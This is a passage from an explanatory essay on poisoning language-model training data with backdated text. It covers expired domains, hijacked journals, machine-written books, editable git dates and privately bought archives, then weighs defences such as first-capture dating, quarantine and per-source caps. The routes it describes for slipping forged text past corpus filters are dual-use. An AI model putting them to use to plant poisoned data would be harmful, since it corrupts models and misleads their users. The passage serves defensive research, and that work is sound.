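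The new owners of The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW), a blog that closed in 2015, made a replacement archive. They bought the domain in 2024 without the old articles, according to Pixel Envy's *Apple Blog TUAW Returns as A.I. Slop*. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* reports that they ran the originals through a summarising tool and published the results under the names of former staff. One former staff member, Christina Warren, found her name on more than 1,500 articles.

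If the rewritten articles kept their original dates, they closely resemble fake-vintage text, because they describe old events under the domain of a site that covered them at the time. Much of the original archive survives on the news site Engadget, so a developer could compare the two versions. If a poisoner chose a dead site whose articles nobody had saved, the change of owner might be the only warning.

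The evidence that expired domains could be used for poisoning still comes from Carlini and colleagues' experiment, not from a known attack.

### Invented back issues

Digital libraries and research repositories usually record when somebody uploaded a file, and the uploader can't change that date. But the uploader often supplies the publication date, and a corpus builder may look only at that one.

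Hijacked journals are the best-documented case of false age in academic publishing. Fraudsters copy a real journal's title and identification number, set up a website and charge authors to publish there. A journal with no past issues would look suspicious, so some fraudsters invent an archive. Abalkina says in *Journal hijacking* that they fill it with papers copied from other hijacked journals or written by AI. Many of the papers listed there are behind a paywall, probably because they don't exist.

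Abalkina (2021) compared these invented archives, found 62 web addresses of hijacked journals, and predicted two cloned sites before they opened. Fraudsters who run several clones tend to reuse material, so finding one site can lead to the others. Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid (2026) also recommend analysing hijacked journals in bulk to find more of them. Retraction Watch, which reports on problems in scientific publishing, keeps a list of hijacked journals that now has 400 entries.

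Some hijacked journals have got into databases that researchers trust. Abalkina counts 67 in Scopus since 2013. In 33 cases the database indexed unauthorised papers, in 23 it linked to the false website, and in 11 it did both. A fraudulent publisher also registered the expired domain of the Russian Law Journal, then accepted hundreds of papers that ended up in the Web of Science database.

These cases are evidence that a false source can get into an index, but weaker evidence that invented back issues can, because hijackers make their money from new papers. A corpus builder who relied on the index to decide which journals were genuine would accept the false source too.

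There is less evidence of forged old text entering through books. 404 Media searched Google Books for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase typical of ChatGPT, and found dozens of books containing it. Some were about AI and quoted the phrase, but many others seemed to be machine-written. Such books could affect Google's Ngram Viewer, which researchers use to track how often words appeared in past years. However, the suspicious titles that ZDNET's *Google Books and Scholar users beware* checked were all dated 2023, so they were not backdated.

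An earlier date doesn't prove that a book is the original. Friedman's *AI copycats becoming frustratingly predictable* describes an AI-made imitation of Andrew Shaffer's colouring book about literary cats. It went on sale on 5 February, six days before the real book. Both dates seem accurate, but a developer who kept the earlier of two similar books would have kept the imitation.

None of these cases involves somebody uploading a newly written book as a nineteenth-century one to influence a model. A wrong catalogue date can get text into a vintage corpus, as happened with TypewriterLM, but a forger would still have to persuade a library to accept the book.

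### Editable dates in code

Git stores two dates for each commit, or recorded change. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), which studies the Linux kernel, explains that the author date is when someone originally made the change, and the commit date is when it was applied to a repository. *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023) warns that the programmer's clock may be wrong.

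Commit dates also change during normal work. Programmers often rebase, or reapply their changes on top of a newer version of the project, which gives the reapplied commits new timestamps. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) concludes that a copied project's history therefore can't reliably show when it received a security fix. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) points out that manual changes can also put commits out of date order and disrupt filters that rely on that order.

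Rebasing usually makes old code look newer, which doesn't help a forger. But legitimate projects also contain odd dates, so an odd date is weak evidence of forgery.

A better check is the hosting site's own record of when a commit arrived. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a study of AI behaviour, uses this record to show that its methods were fixed before its results came in. The researchers marked their plan as final on their own computer on 13 October 2026 and uploaded it to GitHub the next day. Their table of external timestamps uses GitHub's time, 12:25:43 UTC on 14 October. The plan therefore existed by then, whatever their computer's clock showed.

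People have reused old GitHub histories for other reasons. The security company Nisos reports that people it believes to be North Korean IT workers reuse accounts to give invented job applicants a work history. Nisos connected one account to three different names. This fraud relies on the account's existing history, so nobody has to edit a date.

There seems to be no documented case of anyone backdating commits to get code into a training corpus. Anachronisms are unusually easy to find in code because it has to name the other software it uses, as Wright's LaTeX files did.

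### Archives bought in private

A developer may also buy material that was never on the public web, such as a publisher's back files or a company's letters. The seller supplies the dates, and there may be no other copy to check them against.

If a developer had bought a copy of the PhysicsForums database in 2024, it would have included the machine-written posts under their false dates. Bernhardt says that no other staff knew about these posts. The developer could have discovered them by checking the database against old crawls, but this check would be impossible for letters or internal reports that had never been published.

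Archives can also pass through several owners. In *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which buys established news sites and fills them with thousands of AI-generated articles a month. The company began deleting large amounts of content when the reporters asked questions. It then halted publication, at least temporarily, according to *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). Nothing suggests that the company gave its articles false dates, but anyone who later bought the back files would need to know which articles were there before each sale.

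Nobody seems to have tested this route for poisoning. An honest seller could also pass on a forgery without knowing it, because a forger can plant false records to support it, as John Drewe did in art archives.

### Has anyone used backdated text to poison a model?

There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone planting backdated text to poison a language model. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because most such attacks would be hard to notice. Many developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. A poisoned model's wrong answer can look like an ordinary mistake, and a company that traced it to a forgery might not want to disclose it.

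Suppose there have been ten attacks and each had a 2% chance of becoming public. The chance that we would have heard of none is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, it would be about 0.1%. Nobody knows the real rate, but for a handful of careful forgeries it is probably closer to 2% than to 50%.

Nobody seems to have published an account of the PhysicsForums posts until early 2025, almost two years after the first ones appeared, although over 100,000 of them were on a public site and at least one included a statement that its author was a language model. In November 2024 a member noticed that a user had posted in 2022 despite last logging in ten years earlier, but people in the discussion attributed it to a database fault.

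The lack of reports does count against a very large and clumsy campaign, which somebody would probably have found by now.

### A defence for each open route

None of the defences below requires new technology, but all of them reject or delay some genuine old text.

| Open route | Main defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| New crawls sorted by claimed date | Date text by its first independent capture | Old pages that crawlers found late count as new |
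| Expired domains | Compare copies from separate archives, before and after the change of owner | Honest sites also change, and many have only one copy |
| Library and repository uploads | Quarantine newly found "old" text until a second source confirms it | Rare works may have no second source |
| Code histories | Use the hosting site's upload date or an older copy | Old private code that was published recently counts as new |
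| Privately bought archives | Require custody records and check samples | Small archives often lack records |
| Any of these | Cap the weight of any one source | Large, honest sources contribute less |

Dating by first capture would stop the gardening-club article, but the rule has to apply to the text as well as the address. Many of the threads on PhysicsForums were old, so a developer who dated each page by the first capture of its address would have accepted the new posts in them. Checking each passage against older captures would catch such additions, though it takes more storage and computing.

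The biggest drawback of accepting only pages found in older crawls is the loss of genuine old text that nobody captured in time. Suppose a 2026 crawl contains a million pages with claimed dates before 2022. Older crawls include 600,000 of them, and 400 of the remaining 400,000 are forgeries. The rule would keep out all 400 forgeries but also lose 399,600 genuine pages, or 999 for every forgery. These numbers are invented, but the real loss could be large too, as Lu and Setiawan found when they applied a similar rule to web evidence.

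Crawlers are more likely to miss small personal sites, pages behind a login and documents that a family or local museum has only recently scanned. A developer who wants a wide range of human writing might value this material.

Most developers can avoid much of this loss by treating an unproven old page as a new one instead of deleting it. The page then goes through the same filters as everything else from 2026 and loses only any advantage from its date. Developers building a vintage language model can't do this, so they must choose between a smaller corpus and a greater risk of including forgeries.

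Comparing archives helps only if they captured the page independently, which rules out any dates that Archive.today copied from the Wayback Machine. Developers also need to allow for legitimate changes, such as the posts that PhysicsForums imported from MathHelpBoards. A difference between copies is a reason to look more closely, but deleting every changed page would remove a lot of good text.

For library uploads, quarantine gives other people time to object or to find another copy. A developer could set aside a newly found 1890 book until a second library lists it, provided that the second library didn't copy the first one's record. Paid reviewers would need about 33,000 hours to check the 400,000 uncaptured pages from the example, at five minutes per page. Checking a sample would make more sense, along with any documents that support surprising claims or would get extra weight in training.

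For a private archive, custody records should show who held the material, when it was digitised and what has been added since. The developer should confirm at least some of this with someone other than the seller. Old backups would be especially useful, because they show what the archive contained before anyone had a reason to forge documents for a language model. A small newspaper or a family may have no such records or backups, so strictly requiring them would favour large publishers.

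A cap on the number of documents from each source limits the damage when the other checks fail, but it is easy to set too high. In a corpus of 500 million documents, a cap of 0.01% would still allow 50,000 documents from one website, which is 200 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. A cap of 100 documents would force an attacker to use at least three websites to place 250, but it would also exclude nearly all of a large and useful forum.

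The cap also has to count websites with the same owner as one source. Otherwise, the entrepreneur with more than 2,000 revived sites could contribute over 200,000 documents at 100 per site. Registration records often don't show who owns a domain, so a developer would have to look for other connections between sites, such as shared templates or reused articles, much as Abalkina did with hijacked journals.
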